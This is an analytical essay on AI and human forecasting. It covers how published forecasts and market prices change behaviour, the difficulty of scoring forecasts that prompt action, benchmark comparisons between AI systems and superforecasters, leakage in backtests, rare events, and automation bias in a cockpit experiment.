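FedWatch, a tool from the exchange operator CME Group, converts the prices of interest-rate futures into probabilities of changes in US interest rates. In April 2024, after inflation came in higher than expected, the probability of a June rate cut fell from roughly 50% to 19.4% in a day. *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) treats this as one of the clearest cases of a market probability influencing behaviour, because traders and firms used the new figure to hedge and to reprice risk. Their reactions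 then became part of the financial conditions that the Federal Reserve considers when it sets rates. But the inflation report would have changed traders' behaviour even without FedWatch, and CME calculates the probability from their own trades, so the episode can't show how much effect publishing the number had.

A probable hoax provides cleaner evidence. In 2017, an unknown firm called Delphi Analytica published a poll that put the musician Kid Rock ahead of Michigan senator Debbie Stabenow. On the prediction market PredictIt, a contract on Stabenow's re-election fell from 78 cents to 63 before finishing the day at 70, according to *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*. Traders used the poll as a forecast, though it wasn't quite one. If the firm invented the poll, as seems likely, it contained no information about voters, so traders were probably reacting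 only to its publication. Kid Rock shared the result and later talked about running, but never ran.

The best-known case involving AI forecasters is the highly profitable Kalshi trading system that a startup founder described to Alexander. Nobody seems to have measured how much such systems move prices.

### When AI forecasters read prices they have moved

Nechepurenko notes that automated trading systems already look up prediction-market prices when deciding what to buy. If an AI forecaster also trades on its forecasts, it can push a price up and later treat the higher price as evidence of what other traders think.

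Suppose a contract costs 50 cents, and an AI forecaster finds an article that should raise the probability from 50% to 70%. It buys until the price reaches 70 cents. The next day it searches again, finds the same article and the 70-cent price, and treats them as separate evidence. The article multiplies the odds by 7/3, so counting it again raises the forecast to 84%. If the forecaster then buys until the price reaches 84 cents and repeats the search, its forecast rises to 93%, although it has found no new evidence since it first read the article.

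A more cautious forecaster might average the price with its own estimate. This prevents the runaway, but it can still erase other traders' information from the price. Suppose the price starts at 50 cents, the forecaster's own estimate stays at 70%, and it gives the price 80% of the weight. Its trades move the price halfway to its forecast each round. The first forecast is 54%, which moves the price to 52 cents. After ten rounds the price is about 63 cents, and it keeps rising towards 70 unless someone trades against it.

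One system could avoid this by tracking its own trades. But if several vendors' systems had read the same article, each would still take the others' buying as confirmation.

Other traders can profit by breaking the loop. If the true chance is 60%, anyone who sells at 93 cents makes 33 cents on average. This should correct the price quickly in a busy market, but many markets have very little trading. The head of FutureSearch reported in Asterisk (2026) that the median market on how news affects things like inflation or recession had attracted only $13,000 in trading by the end of 2025. No one appears to have measured a case of a price-reading loop, and Nechepurenko calls the strongest claims about AI amplifying market signals speculative.

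### Public forecasts and private knowledge

A widely read forecast can also lead people to neglect what they know themselves. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) shows that this can happen even if everyone is rational. In its model, each person wants to choose a number close to both the truth and the numbers other people choose. A fund manager who plans to sell to other investors next month has both aims, and so does an official who fears being the only one to get something wrong.

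Everyone sees the same public forecast and also has a private estimate, with errors unrelated to anyone else's. The public forecast helps people predict what others will do, so they give it more weight than its accuracy justifies. Let r be the importance of matching others, from 0 to 1. Let α be the precision of the public forecast and β that of a private estimate, where precision is 1 divided by the error variance. The weight on the public forecast is then

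α / (α + (1 − r)β).

Suppose private estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and the public forecast is worse, at 20 points.

| Situation | Weight on public forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| No public forecast | 0% | 100 |
| Public forecast, people care only about accuracy (r = 0) | 20% | 80 |
| Public forecast, people mostly want to match others (r = 0.75) | 50% | 125 |
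| As above, but the public forecast is as precise as private estimates | 80% | 68 |

In the third row, everyone is less accurate with the public forecast than without it. They agree more closely, but in Morris and Shin's model one person's gain from matching others is another's loss, so total welfare depends only on accuracy. A better public forecast always helps when people have no useful private information.

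Svensson (2005), in a reply also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, argued that more public information is good except in very special circumstances. In the model, a small improvement to the public forecast does harm only if the forecast is less than an eighth as precise as private estimates, which means its errors are almost three times as large. In the example, the forecast is a quarter as precise, so improving it would help, although withdrawing it would help more. Svensson used equal precision as the benchmark, as in the last row, where people are better off with the forecast than without it. Morris, Shin and Tong, in a response with the same title, accepted that Svensson had opened a debate about the size of the harm, which they had shown to be possible in principle.

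Later findings are mixed. *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information* (James and Lawler, 2007) added a central bank that can act on its information as well as announce it, and found that this considerably strengthened the case against disclosure. *Measuring agents' reaction to private and public information in games* (Cornand and Heinemann, 2014) tested a version of the game in a laboratory and found that people gave the public signal more weight than their private one, but less than the theory predicts.

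This is fairly reassuring for ordinary questions, since the best AI forecasters are probably at least as precise as most institutions' own analysts. The danger is greater when an institution knows something that has never been in the news. For example, a port operator might know that its cranes are failing and still plan around a public forecast that the port will stay open.

The effect also requires people to know that others have seen the forecast. Asterisk argues that chatbots already give many people implicit forecasts, such as when someone asks about the risks in a business plan. A person who gets a probability this way may not realise that thousands of others got a similar one. That person therefore has less reason to give it extra weight, although all of them can still make the same mistake.

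### Forecasts as news

Joe Biden did badly in his debate with Donald Trump on 27 June 2024. On Polymarket, the odds that he would withdraw from the race rose from about 19% before the debate to 33% during it and roughly 50% the next day. He withdrew on 21 July. Nechepurenko argues that odds like these let donors, journalists and party officials see what others believe, which makes it easier for them to act together. But these people had also watched the debate and read the polls, and Nechepurenko accepts that the evidence can't show whether the odds hastened Biden's decision.

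To predict which price changes will influence people, Nechepurenko multiplies three quantities: how well the change persists, how one-sided the trading is, and how widely that trading is spread among traders. The table shows the resulting index for Polymarket's contract on a Trump victory.

| Event in 2024 | Immediate change | Change after four hours | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden–Trump debate | +11 points | +2 points | about 0.15 |
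| Attempted assassination of Trump | +11 points | +11 points | about 0.68 |
| Biden's withdrawal | −4 points | −2 points | about 0.22 |

On this measure, only the price change after the assassination attempt was likely to have a strong influence. Nechepurenko didn't check this against donations, endorsements or news coverage. The index values are rough, because Nechepurenko judged the one-sidedness of trading from other researchers' descriptions and assumed that trading was spread among traders in the same way for all three events. One-sided trading raises the index, and a manipulator's buying is one-sided, so a high value doesn't mean the price is right.

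Clinton and Huang, in *Prediction Markets?*, studied more than 2,500 political markets from the last five weeks of the 2024 campaign. Polymarket, the largest and most widely cited platform, was the least accurate, with 67% of its markets predicting the outcome better than chance. The figure was 78% on Kalshi and 93% on PredictIt, which had little trading.

Part of the gap comes from Polymarket's many niche bets, such as whether a candidate would say a particular word in a speech, which were the least accurate. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025) reports that Polymarket and Kalshi did not differ significantly in accuracy once Clinton and Huang accounted for the type of market, although PredictIt was still more accurate than both. The results therefore don't show that attention makes a market less accurate, but they are a good reason not to treat attention as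 a sign of accuracy. CNN and CNBC have since agreed to carry Kalshi's probabilities.

Evidence that such numbers change votes is weaker. Nechepurenko cites earlier research that found mixed effects on voters, and people often overstate these effects. Nechepurenko expects donors and party officials to react much more strongly than voters.

### Officials and averted crises

In 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention projected that West Africa could have up to 1.4 million Ebola cases by early 2015 without further intervention. The epidemic ended with fewer than 30,000 reported cases. According to a later account quoted in *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*, the projection was a "call to arms" that helped trigger the international response.

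Officials can also respond to a general expectation. FBI director James Comey later acknowledged that he assumed Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 election, and that this was a factor in his decision to tell Congress, days before the vote, about a reopened investigation into her emails. His testimony is unusually direct, but he didn't identify a particular forecast.

There seems to be no comparable case involving an AI forecaster. Officials also ignore many forecasts. For example, Kalshi ran weekly markets on Covid-19 cases from 2021, but Asterisk found no sign that any hospital system or disease agency used them.

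When officials act on a forecast, they make it harder to judge. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of 100 countries a 60% chance of a food crisis if nobody intervenes. Officials read the warnings and avert half of the 60 crises that would have happened. Only 30 occur, so the forecaster seems to have overstated the risk by a factor of two. Its Brier score is 0.30, worse than the 0.24 expected if nobody had acted.

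A rival that gave every country a 30% chance would score 0.21, even though it badly underestimated the danger. If the government then switches to the rival and considers 30% too low to act on, 60 crises occur and the rival's score worsens to 0.33. Retraining can have the same effect even if the government doesn't switch. A model trained on the first set of outcomes would learn that these warning signs lead to a crisis only 30% of the time, and its next warnings might be too weak to prompt a response.

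The 60% was right as an estimate of what would happen without new action, but too high as a forecast of what would happen once officials had read it. A forecast of 30% would have stayed accurate after officials read it only if they had responded to it as strongly as they did to 60%.

### What to record

To score such forecasts fairly, the forecaster and its users need to record more than a probability and an outcome.

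| Record | Why the scorer needs it |
|---|---|
| The exact question, including any assumption about what officials will do | A forecast of what happens without action shouldn't count as wrong because someone acted |
| When the forecast came out, and who received it | A response that began earlier can't be due to the forecast |
| The market prices and other forecasts that the system read | The system may have repeated a price that its own trades had moved |
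| What the recipients did, and what they had already planned | Without this, nobody can tell an averted crisis from a false alarm |

When a forecaster predicts disaster everywhere, its defenders can always claim that its warnings prevented the disasters that didn't happen. The last row also provides a check on this claim, which fails if the records show that nobody sent food, changed a policy or moved money.

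Even complete records don't show what would have happened without the response. Scoring only the countries where nobody acted solves this problem only if officials chose where to act at random. Suppose they prevent every crisis in 50 of the 100 countries. If they chose at random, about 30 of the other 50 have a crisis, and the 60% forecast looks right. But officials usually help where the danger seems greatest. If the risk was 80% in the countries they chose and 40% in the rest, only about 20 of the other 50 have a crisis, and the forecaster again looks too pessimistic.

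The records should therefore include how officials assessed each country before deciding, so scorers can compare similar cases. If there isn't enough money to help every country at once, choosing at random among equally urgent cases would provide better evidence.

### An AI whose predictions came true

People can also make a forecaster look more accurate than it is. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, tested this with a version of Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment from decision theory. Participants could take both Box A and Box B, or only Box B. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. The prediction was already fixed, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking only Box B. But people who believed that the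 AI could foresee their choice might leave the $1 behind, hoping that it had predicted this and that Box B held $3.

In Study 4, 201 people played five rounds and saw a prediction attributed to an AI after each one. The predictions were fixed. For 100 people the prediction was always that they would take only Box B, and for the other 101 it was always that they would take both boxes. Accuracy still rose from 50.7% in the first round to 59.2% in the last, which Naito and Shirado describe as consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy.

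The rise came from the group that the AI always predicted would take both boxes. By the last round, about 69% of them did, while the AI was still right only about half the time in the other group. Box B was empty in every round for the first group, so taking it alone paid nothing and taking both paid $1. People in that group may just have learned which choice paid. A comparison group with an always-empty box and no AI could have tested this, but the study didn't include one.

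Belief in the AI may have slowed the rise. In the last round, 30.6% of this group still took only Box B, compared with 15.3% in an earlier one-round study in which a random generator determined the contents. Naito and Shirado see this as a lasting influence of AI prediction, which, if they are right, made people less likely to do what the AI had predicted.

The experiment shows that a forecaster's record can improve without the forecaster getting better at forecasting. This is most relevant where a prediction also controls someone's rewards, as when a lender refuses a loan because it expects a default. It is much weaker evidence about strikes, wars or elections, where the forecast doesn't reward anyone for making it come true. The stakes were also only a few dollars, and people were responding to predictions about their own choices. The effect isn't specific to AI either. In another study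 by Naito and Shirado, which used hypothetical scenarios, people gave up the sure gain in 26.7% of cases after an AI prediction, 36.6% after a human expert's prediction and 10.6% without a prediction.

### Prediction as an exercise of power

In *Prophecy* (Véliz and Green, 2026), a podcast about her book of the same name, the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz describes a similar process in hiring. In her example, every employer's algorithm rejects an applicant, who stays out of work. A company can then cite the applicant's unemployment as proof that its algorithm was right.

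The central claim of Véliz's book, as quoted in The Philosopher's *Prediction, Power, and the Fight for the Future* (2026), is that "Predictions are often power moves disguised as quests for knowledge." She argues that a statement about the future can't be a fact, because facts belong to the past and present, and that it often works more like a command. Telling someone it will rain is a way of telling them to take an umbrella, and when a financial agency predicts trouble for a country, investors flee and the trouble arrives. The people who make predictions often have an interest in the result, and those with the most authority have the most influence.

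Martin Cohen, The Philosopher's reviewer, objects that some statements about the future are plainly true, such as that two plus two will equal four tomorrow. Cohen also asks whether people trying to protect civilians from bombing are wrong to care about possible futures and worldly power. Another objection is that anyone can test a forecaster's calibration over many questions, at least where people's reactions to the forecasts haven't distorted the record.

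The most important reply is that a forecast serves its purpose when it prompts people to prevent a disaster. The Ebola projection certainly influenced governments, but it showed them what might happen if they did nothing, and they could choose to act. An applicant rejected because of a prediction has no such choice, and may never learn that a prediction was involved.

Véliz accepts part of this. In *Prophecy, Prediction, and Power with Carissa Véliz* (McBrien, Véliz and Patja, 2026), another podcast, she encourages people to both predict and prepare, and says she checks a weather app every day. Her main concern is predictions about people, because predictions about things don't affect the things. That distinction is useful but imprecise, since the people who spread a virus can react to a forecast about it even though the virus can't.

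Véliz's strongest example may be legal insurance. In the UK, she says, an insurer may fund a case only if it thinks the chance of winning is at least 51%. Someone who is given a 45% chance and can't pay for the case themselves may never get to court because of that forecast, and then nobody finds out whether it was right. An insurer could test its forecasts by funding a few randomly chosen cases below the threshold.

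## When a good track record does not carry over to new questions

Validating a forecaster means testing it on resolved questions of the same kind as the ones its users will ask. An insurer, for example, can fund a few of the cases it would normally turn down and see how many succeed. A good record on the cases the insurer accepts can't replace this test, since a forecaster might judge strong cases well and weak ones badly.

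AI forecasters' track records come from tournament and benchmark questions. Hospitals, charities and ministries often have other questions, and nobody has tested the systems on many of those.

### Three claims about accuracy

A vendor that calls its system accurate could mean that the system has a good average score, is well calibrated, or does well on the customer's kind of question. The customer needs the last of these, and a good average score and good calibration don't guarantee it.

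Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to each of 100 events, and 20 of them happen. Overall, it is perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score is 0.16. But 80 of the questions were about economic data, and only 10 of those events happened. The other 20 were about political crises, and 10 of those happened. On the political questions its Brier score was 0.34, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%.

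Benchmarks mix questions in proportions that few users would choose. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that about half of 6,402 ForecastBench questions came from a single database of armed conflict. AI systems also do better on some types of question than others. In the Forecasting Research Institute's early results in July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on automatically generated questions about data series, but only two did so on questions from prediction platforms, which more often require judgement about one-off events.

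Human forecasters' track records can also fail to carry over to new questions. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that people who were good at forecasting AI's technical progress have done worse on the politics and culture around it. The technical predictions in *What 2026 Looks Like*, a well-known forecast, mostly held up, but the political ones mostly didn't.

### What the parity results support

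ForecastBench's human scores come from 39 superforecasters who answered one set of questions on 21 July 2024. Today's systems answer different questions, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. On questions from prediction platforms, it subtracts the squared error of the market price from the forecaster's own, and lower scores are better. If a superforecaster gave 70% to an event that the market put at 60%, and it happened, the adjusted score would be 0.09 − 0.16 = −0.07. An AI system that gave 90% to a different event, which the market put at 95%, would get 0.01 − 0.0025 = 0.0075 if it happened. The superforecaster would score better despite the larger raw error.

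Questions about data series have no market price, so the institute estimates their difficulty from the scores of everyone who answered them. If an older model trailed the superforecasters by 0.03 in 2024, and a new system beats that model by 0.03 in 2026, the new system is rated equal to the superforecasters. But the older model's knowledge is more out of date by then, which makes the new system look better than it is. To limit this problem, the institute drops models from the calculation once they are more than a year past their training cutoff, but new systems must then be compared with the superforecasters through a longer chain of models. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger acknowledged in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5 shared no questions with the superforecasters, so its standing against them was entirely an extrapolation.

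*The copier line* also examined whether question difficulty distorts the market adjustment. The adjustment is fair only if forecasters gain equally on the market whether questions are easy or hard, and on average they gain more on hard ones. But correcting for the questions the superforecasters happened to get barely changes their adjusted score, from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

Sampling error is a bigger problem, because only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions have resolved. Their true adjusted score could plausibly be anywhere from −0.035 to −0.002, and the score for Cassi's system could be anywhere from −0.040 to −0.006. The gap of 0.005 between them could easily be due to chance, but that doesn't show that they are equally accurate.

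The superforecasters and the AI systems also had a market price for each of these questions, which many users won't have. The institute tested its own basic models, which can't search for news, with and without the price. They scored 68.1 on the Brier Index with it and 51.5 without it, which is little better than always answering 50%. Repeating the price would have scored 70.9. The best systems do search, so they would probably lose much less without the price. But Good Judgment summarises a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions in which an AI system relied heavily on market prices and only matched the market. Good Judgment also objects that ForecastBench's superforecasters worked largely alone, although superforecasters usually do better in teams.

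FutureEval needs no adjustment for difficulty, because people and bots answer the same questions in the same months, but its sample is small. In spring 2026 the professional and bot teams had 99 questions in common, and Metaculus gives a 95% confidence interval that runs from the bots trailing by 4.87 points to the bots leading by 2.37. On a yes-or-no question, this means the professionals might be giving the actual outcome about 5% more probability than the bots, in relative terms, or the bots might be giving it about 2% more. Narrowing the interval to one point on either side of its center would take about 1,300 questions.

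The two projects have different weaknesses but reach similar results, so the best AI systems are probably close to top human forecasters on clearly worded public questions that resolve within months. However, FutureEval's near-tie is between teams. Nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot in spring, and four did in summer, so a customer who buys one system gets a weaker forecaster than the team. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round of superforecasts for autumn 2026, but the results don't seem to be out yet.

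Choosing the top forecaster from a long list adds another bias. Suppose 100 questions all depend on an election with even odds. An honest forecaster answers 50% to each and scores 0.25, where lower is better. A gambler who picks a winner and answers every question with certainty scores either 0 or 1, for an average of 0.5. If ten gamblers enter, some will probably guess right and rank first, and a customer who picks the leader will get a bad forecaster. Paleka and colleagues say it is unclear whether current AI forecasters behave like this, but ForecastBench has tested over 500 entries, so its leader has probably had some luck.

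### When the test contains the answer

Waiting for questions to resolve is slow, so developers often run backtests, in which a system answers past questions as if it were an earlier date. The danger is that the system can look up the answers.

In 2024, several papers reported that language models rivalled or beat human forecasters. FutureSearch published a critique of four of them that September, disclosing a commercial interest in the subject. The boldest of the four, *LLMs Are Superhuman Forecasters* by Phan, Khoja and colleagues, tested GPT-4o with basic search on 177 past Metaculus questions. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of eleven Metaculus analyses, the system's Brier score was 0.0999, slightly worse than the human crowd's 0.0952. The system beat the crowd, with a score of 0.0934, only after a statistical correction that the researchers didn't apply to the crowd.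 Misdated search results may also have given the system news from after the forecast date, and an informal test on other questions didn't reproduce the result.

Another problem, besides leakage, was that Schoenegger and colleagues counted two groups as equally accurate if their Brier scores differed by no more than 0.081. The human crowd scored 0.19 and someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25, so by this standard they were equally accurate.

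FutureSearch concluded that no AI system at the time was likely to be close to the best human forecasters. The critics were right about the evidence, though live tests two years later showed the gap had nearly closed.

Paleka and colleagues later catalogued how answers leak into backtests, including through the choice of questions. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If a backtest run in 2025 uses only questions that have resolved, a system that knows the date can infer that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. In one earlier dataset, at least 10% of the questions were trivial for a system that knew they had resolved. If a system scores 0.20 on ordinary questions and 0 on the trivial ones, where lower is better, that 10% lowers its average to 0.18, a bigger change than the gap between many rival forecasters.

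Search engines leak later information in subtler ways. Paleka and colleagues restricted a search to the months before October 2024 and still found a page dated January about the winner of that October's Nobel Peace Prize. A search for "wuhan" limited to 2018 and earlier prominently featured the city's virology institute, which few people outside the field had heard of at the time. Even if every article predated the cutoff, the ranking would still reveal what later became important.

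A small leak of information about the outcome can greatly reduce a forecast's error. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) model a leak as moving the forecast a fraction w of the way towards the outcome, which shrinks the squared error to (1 − w)² of its size without the leak. Suppose the forecast without the leak was 40% and the event happened, for a squared error of 0.36. Moving the forecast halfway to the outcome, to 70%, cuts the squared error by three-quarters, to 0.09.

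In this model, leakage helps most on questions where the forecast would have been badly wrong without it and the training text covered the outcome well. A leaky backtest therefore exaggerates most a system's ability to foresee surprises, the skill many users want most.

The usual check for leakage is whether a model scores better on questions from before its training cutoff than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie show that this check can raise false alarms. They tested five leading models only on questions that had resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so no outcome could have leaked. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier of these questions, because a model knows more about the period close to its cutoff. A sudden jump in error at the cutoff is better evidence of leakage, as is a comparison with a similar model that can't have seen the outcomes. With these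 methods, they found one sign of leakage at a cutoff among leading models, and no significant leakage in five models whose scores had looked suspicious. They could have missed smaller leaks.

Outcome leakage doesn't explain the 2026 parity results, which come from live questions. Leakage matters more when a vendor offers a backtest as evidence of how well a forecaster will do on a new type of question.

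### Conditional, causal and long-range questions

Forecasting companies already sell conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a stock-market crash if the Democrats win an election. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. In November 2026, the institute's experts thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, and they are working on a better measurement.

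Conditional forecasts take longer to validate because nobody can score them unless the condition comes true. If 100 forecasts each have a condition with a 20% chance, only about 20 can be scored. The forecaster's estimate of how much the condition matters can't be tested directly, because people see what happens either with the condition or without it, but not both.

A correct conditional forecast can also mislead someone who wants to know about causes. Suppose the economy has a 40% chance of being bad in 2026. The Democrats win 80% of the time if the economy is bad and 40% of the time if it is good, and the election result has no effect on the economy. A bad economy has a 70% chance of lasting into 2027, and a good one has a 20% chance of turning bad. The correct forecast for a bad economy in 2027 is then 49% if the Democrats win and 29% if they lose. A voter could easily conclude that electing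 Democrats damages the economy, but the two forecasts differ only because a bad economy makes a Democratic win more likely.

An AI forecaster can try to solve this by also conditioning on the earlier economy and other likely causes. Ten yes-or-no variables produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team to work through but not for software. At least one company does something similar, although Alexander knows of no studies of how well it works. The institute is testing causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows. They can then check the forecasts against the correct answers, but a system that forecasts causes and effects well in a game may still miss the causes that matter in an economy.

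A simpler problem with long-range forecasts is that they can't be checked for years. FutureSearch gave a 7% chance that colds would halve by 2040, and nobody will know whether it was right until about 2041, when the system that made the forecast will be long obsolete. FutureEval's spring questions all resolved by May. ForecastBench includes distant questions, but Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* noted in early 2026 that the longer-range ones were still unresolved.

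Scoring only the distant questions that resolve early would favor forecasters who give high probabilities. Suppose 100 questions ask whether something will happen by 2036, and each event has a 20% chance, spread evenly over ten years. After two years, about four events have happened, and no question has resolved "no" because that can't happen until 2036. On those four questions, a forecaster who correctly said 20% gets a Brier score of 0.64, while one who wrongly said 90% gets 0.01, and lower scores are better.

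### Rare events

If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to events whose true chance is 3%, an insurer relying on it might charge $15,000 for a policy that pays $1 million if such an event happens. The insurer would expect to gain $5,000 per policy on average but would actually lose $15,000. A record of 100 such forecasts would often not reveal the error.

| Events in 100 unrelated questions | If the true chance is 1% | If the true chance is 3% |
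|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 5% |
| One | 37% | 15% |
| Two | 18% | 23% |
| Three or more | 8% | 58% |

If the true chance is 3%, at most one event happens about 19% of the time:

0.97¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.03 × 0.97⁹⁹ ≈ 0.19.

The insurer would then see what it would expect from a correct 1% forecast. With 500 questions, an insurer that distrusted the forecaster after ten or more events would catch the error about 93% of the time and wrongly distrust a correct forecaster about 3% of the time. These rates hold only if the questions are unrelated. Questions about 500 banks in one financial crisis are closer to a single test. The record is even harder to interpret if a warning leads people to prevent the event.

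Saying 1% when the true chance is 3% worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.02², or 0.0004. Paleka and colleagues give an example with 50 questions that are coin flips and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who foresees every rare event perfectly but has no insight into the coin flips scores 0.125. A second forecaster, with no special knowledge of the rare events, lowers the error on the coin flips from 0.25 to 0.15 and scores about 0.10. A leaderboard would rank the second forecaster higher, even though a buyer worried about disasters would want the one who foresees the rare events.

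### AI progress and the Millennium Problem forecast

According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. The Millennium Problems are seven mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize. Live Science reported that OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, on 8 September.

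This miss alone proves little. Even if a forecaster's probabilities are accurate, there is a 64% chance that at least one of twenty unrelated events will happen when each has a 5% chance, so anyone who searches past forecasts for an embarrassing miss will usually find one.

Several misses in the same direction are harder to attribute to luck than one. In September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported how well experts had predicted AI's scores on three tests. The experts had given probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the results that followed, and superforecasters had underestimated progress even more. None of these results is shocking on its own, but if they were unrelated, the chance of all three would be about 2%. They probably were related, since one burst of progress could raise every score, and if the scores always rose together, the chance could be as high as 21%. Misses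 from different years are therefore better evidence against luck than several from the same year.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most forecasts also underestimated AI progress over the past 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts less. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Forecasts of AI's forecasting ability were also too conservative. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat ForecastBench's human benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. The institute announced that July that AI had probably reached parity. In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues had extrapolated a linear trend to get a date of November 2026.

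Most of this evidence concerns people, and some of the experts Alexander consulted doubt that AI progress is a special problem. But AI forecasters could plausibly have the same weakness, because Metaculus' prompt includes a reminder to favour the status quo. That is good advice on most subjects, but it may be bad advice about a field changing this fast. A user could raise the forecasts to compensate, just as they could correct for the models' lean towards "yes", but raising them would make them less accurate if progress slowed.

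### Consistency checks

Some errors can be detected before the outcome is known, because probabilities must be consistent with each other. The chance that a war ends by June can't exceed the chance that it ends by December, and the chances that an event will and won't happen must add to 100%. If a system gives a 60% chance of a strike and, when asked separately, a 55% chance of no strike, at least one answer must be off by 7.5 points or more. Someone who used those forecasts as prices and bought a $1 contract on each outcome would spend $1.15 and get back $1.

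These checks are especially useful for conditional and long-range questions, where outcomes are scarce or late. In the election example, the Democrats win 56% of the time, so the overall chance of a bad economy in 2027 has to be

0.56 × 49% + 0.44 × 29% ≈ 40%.

If a system gives those conditional forecasts but says 55% when asked about the economy alone, it has made a mistake somewhere. A user can also reword a question to see whether the answer changes. Xu and colleagues cite sensitivity to small changes in the input as part of the negative evidence on language-model forecasters, and Paleka and colleagues noted in 2025 that models weren't very consistent.

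Passing the consistency checks is much weaker evidence of good judgement than failing them is of bad judgement. A system that gives a bank run 1% and no run 99% is consistent, even if the true chance is 3%. The election forecasts also pass, but they would still mislead a voter about causes. If a system relies on a false news story or tends to underestimate change, its related answers will all shift together and can remain consistent. Developers can also produce consistency easily by calculating one answer from another, which doesn't improve the underlying judgement.

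### The case for using untested forecasts

People have to make decisions about the 2030s and about rare disasters even if nobody has validated a forecaster on such questions. The alternative to an AI forecast is usually a human one, and few organisations track how accurate their own people's forecasts are. Superforecasters missed AI progress too, and hiring a team of them is too slow and expensive for most decisions. Prediction markets cover only a small range of topics.

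There is also some reason to expect skill to carry over. FutureEval's spring questions came from 17 categories, including law, space, elections and health, so the bots' results can't come from knowing one subject well. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, now thinks AI forecasters can reason through questions the way a skilled person does.

An AI forecaster could still outperform an organisation's staff if only part of its advantage carries over to new questions. Suppose the staff would score 0.20 on the organisation's questions, where lower is better, and the AI forecaster scores 0.12 on similar questions in a tournament. If half of that advantage disappears on the organisation's own questions, the AI forecaster scores 0.16, which is still better than the staff. This argument is good for a charity with no forecasting experience and a question much like those in tournaments. It is weaker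 for a port operator whose engineers know things that can't be found by searching, and for rare disasters, where neither people nor machines have a record long enough to compare.

An organisation that makes many similar decisions can validate the AI itself by scoring the AI's forecasts alongside its staff's unaided ones. If the difference between the two squared errors has a standard deviation of 0.15 from question to question, about 70 questions are usually enough to detect a difference of 0.05 in average Brier score. Detecting a difference of 0.02 takes about 440. At the $8 that Alexander paid for the forecast about colds, 70 forecasts would cost $560. Most of the effort goes into writing clear questions and waiting for the answers.

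## Deference to machine probabilities and false precision

An organisation that has tested an AI forecaster still has to decide how much weight to give its forecasts. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, and it leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong output, as when a port operator accepts a forecast of a 3% chance of closure without reading its engineers' report on the failing cranes. An omission error is missing something because the machine didn't flag it. A ministry that gets a weekly list of likely crises from an AI forecaster might overlook a drought that isn't on the list, even though its field office has reported failed rains.

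People can follow a machine's wrong answer without being biased. Suppose an AI is right on 75% of yes-or-no questions, a person is right on 60%, and the person can't tell which of the AI's answers are wrong. The person does best by always following the AI, including on the 25% of questions it gets wrong. A better test for bias is whether people rely on the machine less when it is less reliable. An analyst would fail this test by giving an AI forecaster 70% of the weight both on elections, where it has a good record, and on rare disasters, where it has none.

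### A cockpit experiment

In 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published what Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) called the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer aid. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes how eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and four gauges, and pressed a button whenever they passed a waypoint or a gauge went into the red.

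Half the students also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid could make mistakes, but said that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on another six.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, of the six that the aid didn't announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
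| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 (65%) | None given |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid caused both kinds of error, but the students who had it still did better overall. They gave about 11 more correct responses than students without it on the 88 ordinary events, and about 6 fewer on the other 12. The aid was therefore worth having unless a mistake on one of those 12 events did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a mistake on an ordinary event.

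The students underestimated the aid, judging it about 82% reliable on average when it was actually 94% reliable, yet they still followed most of its wrong instructions. Students who gave higher estimates of how often the aid was wrong followed fewer of its wrong instructions (a correlation of −0.44), but this may be because students who checked the gauges noticed more of its mistakes.

Professional pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, but later said that the warning alone wasn't enough evidence of a fire.

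Someone using an AI forecast can rarely check it against anything like a gauge that is always right. This makes wrong forecasts harder to catch, but it also makes deference more reasonable than it was for the students.

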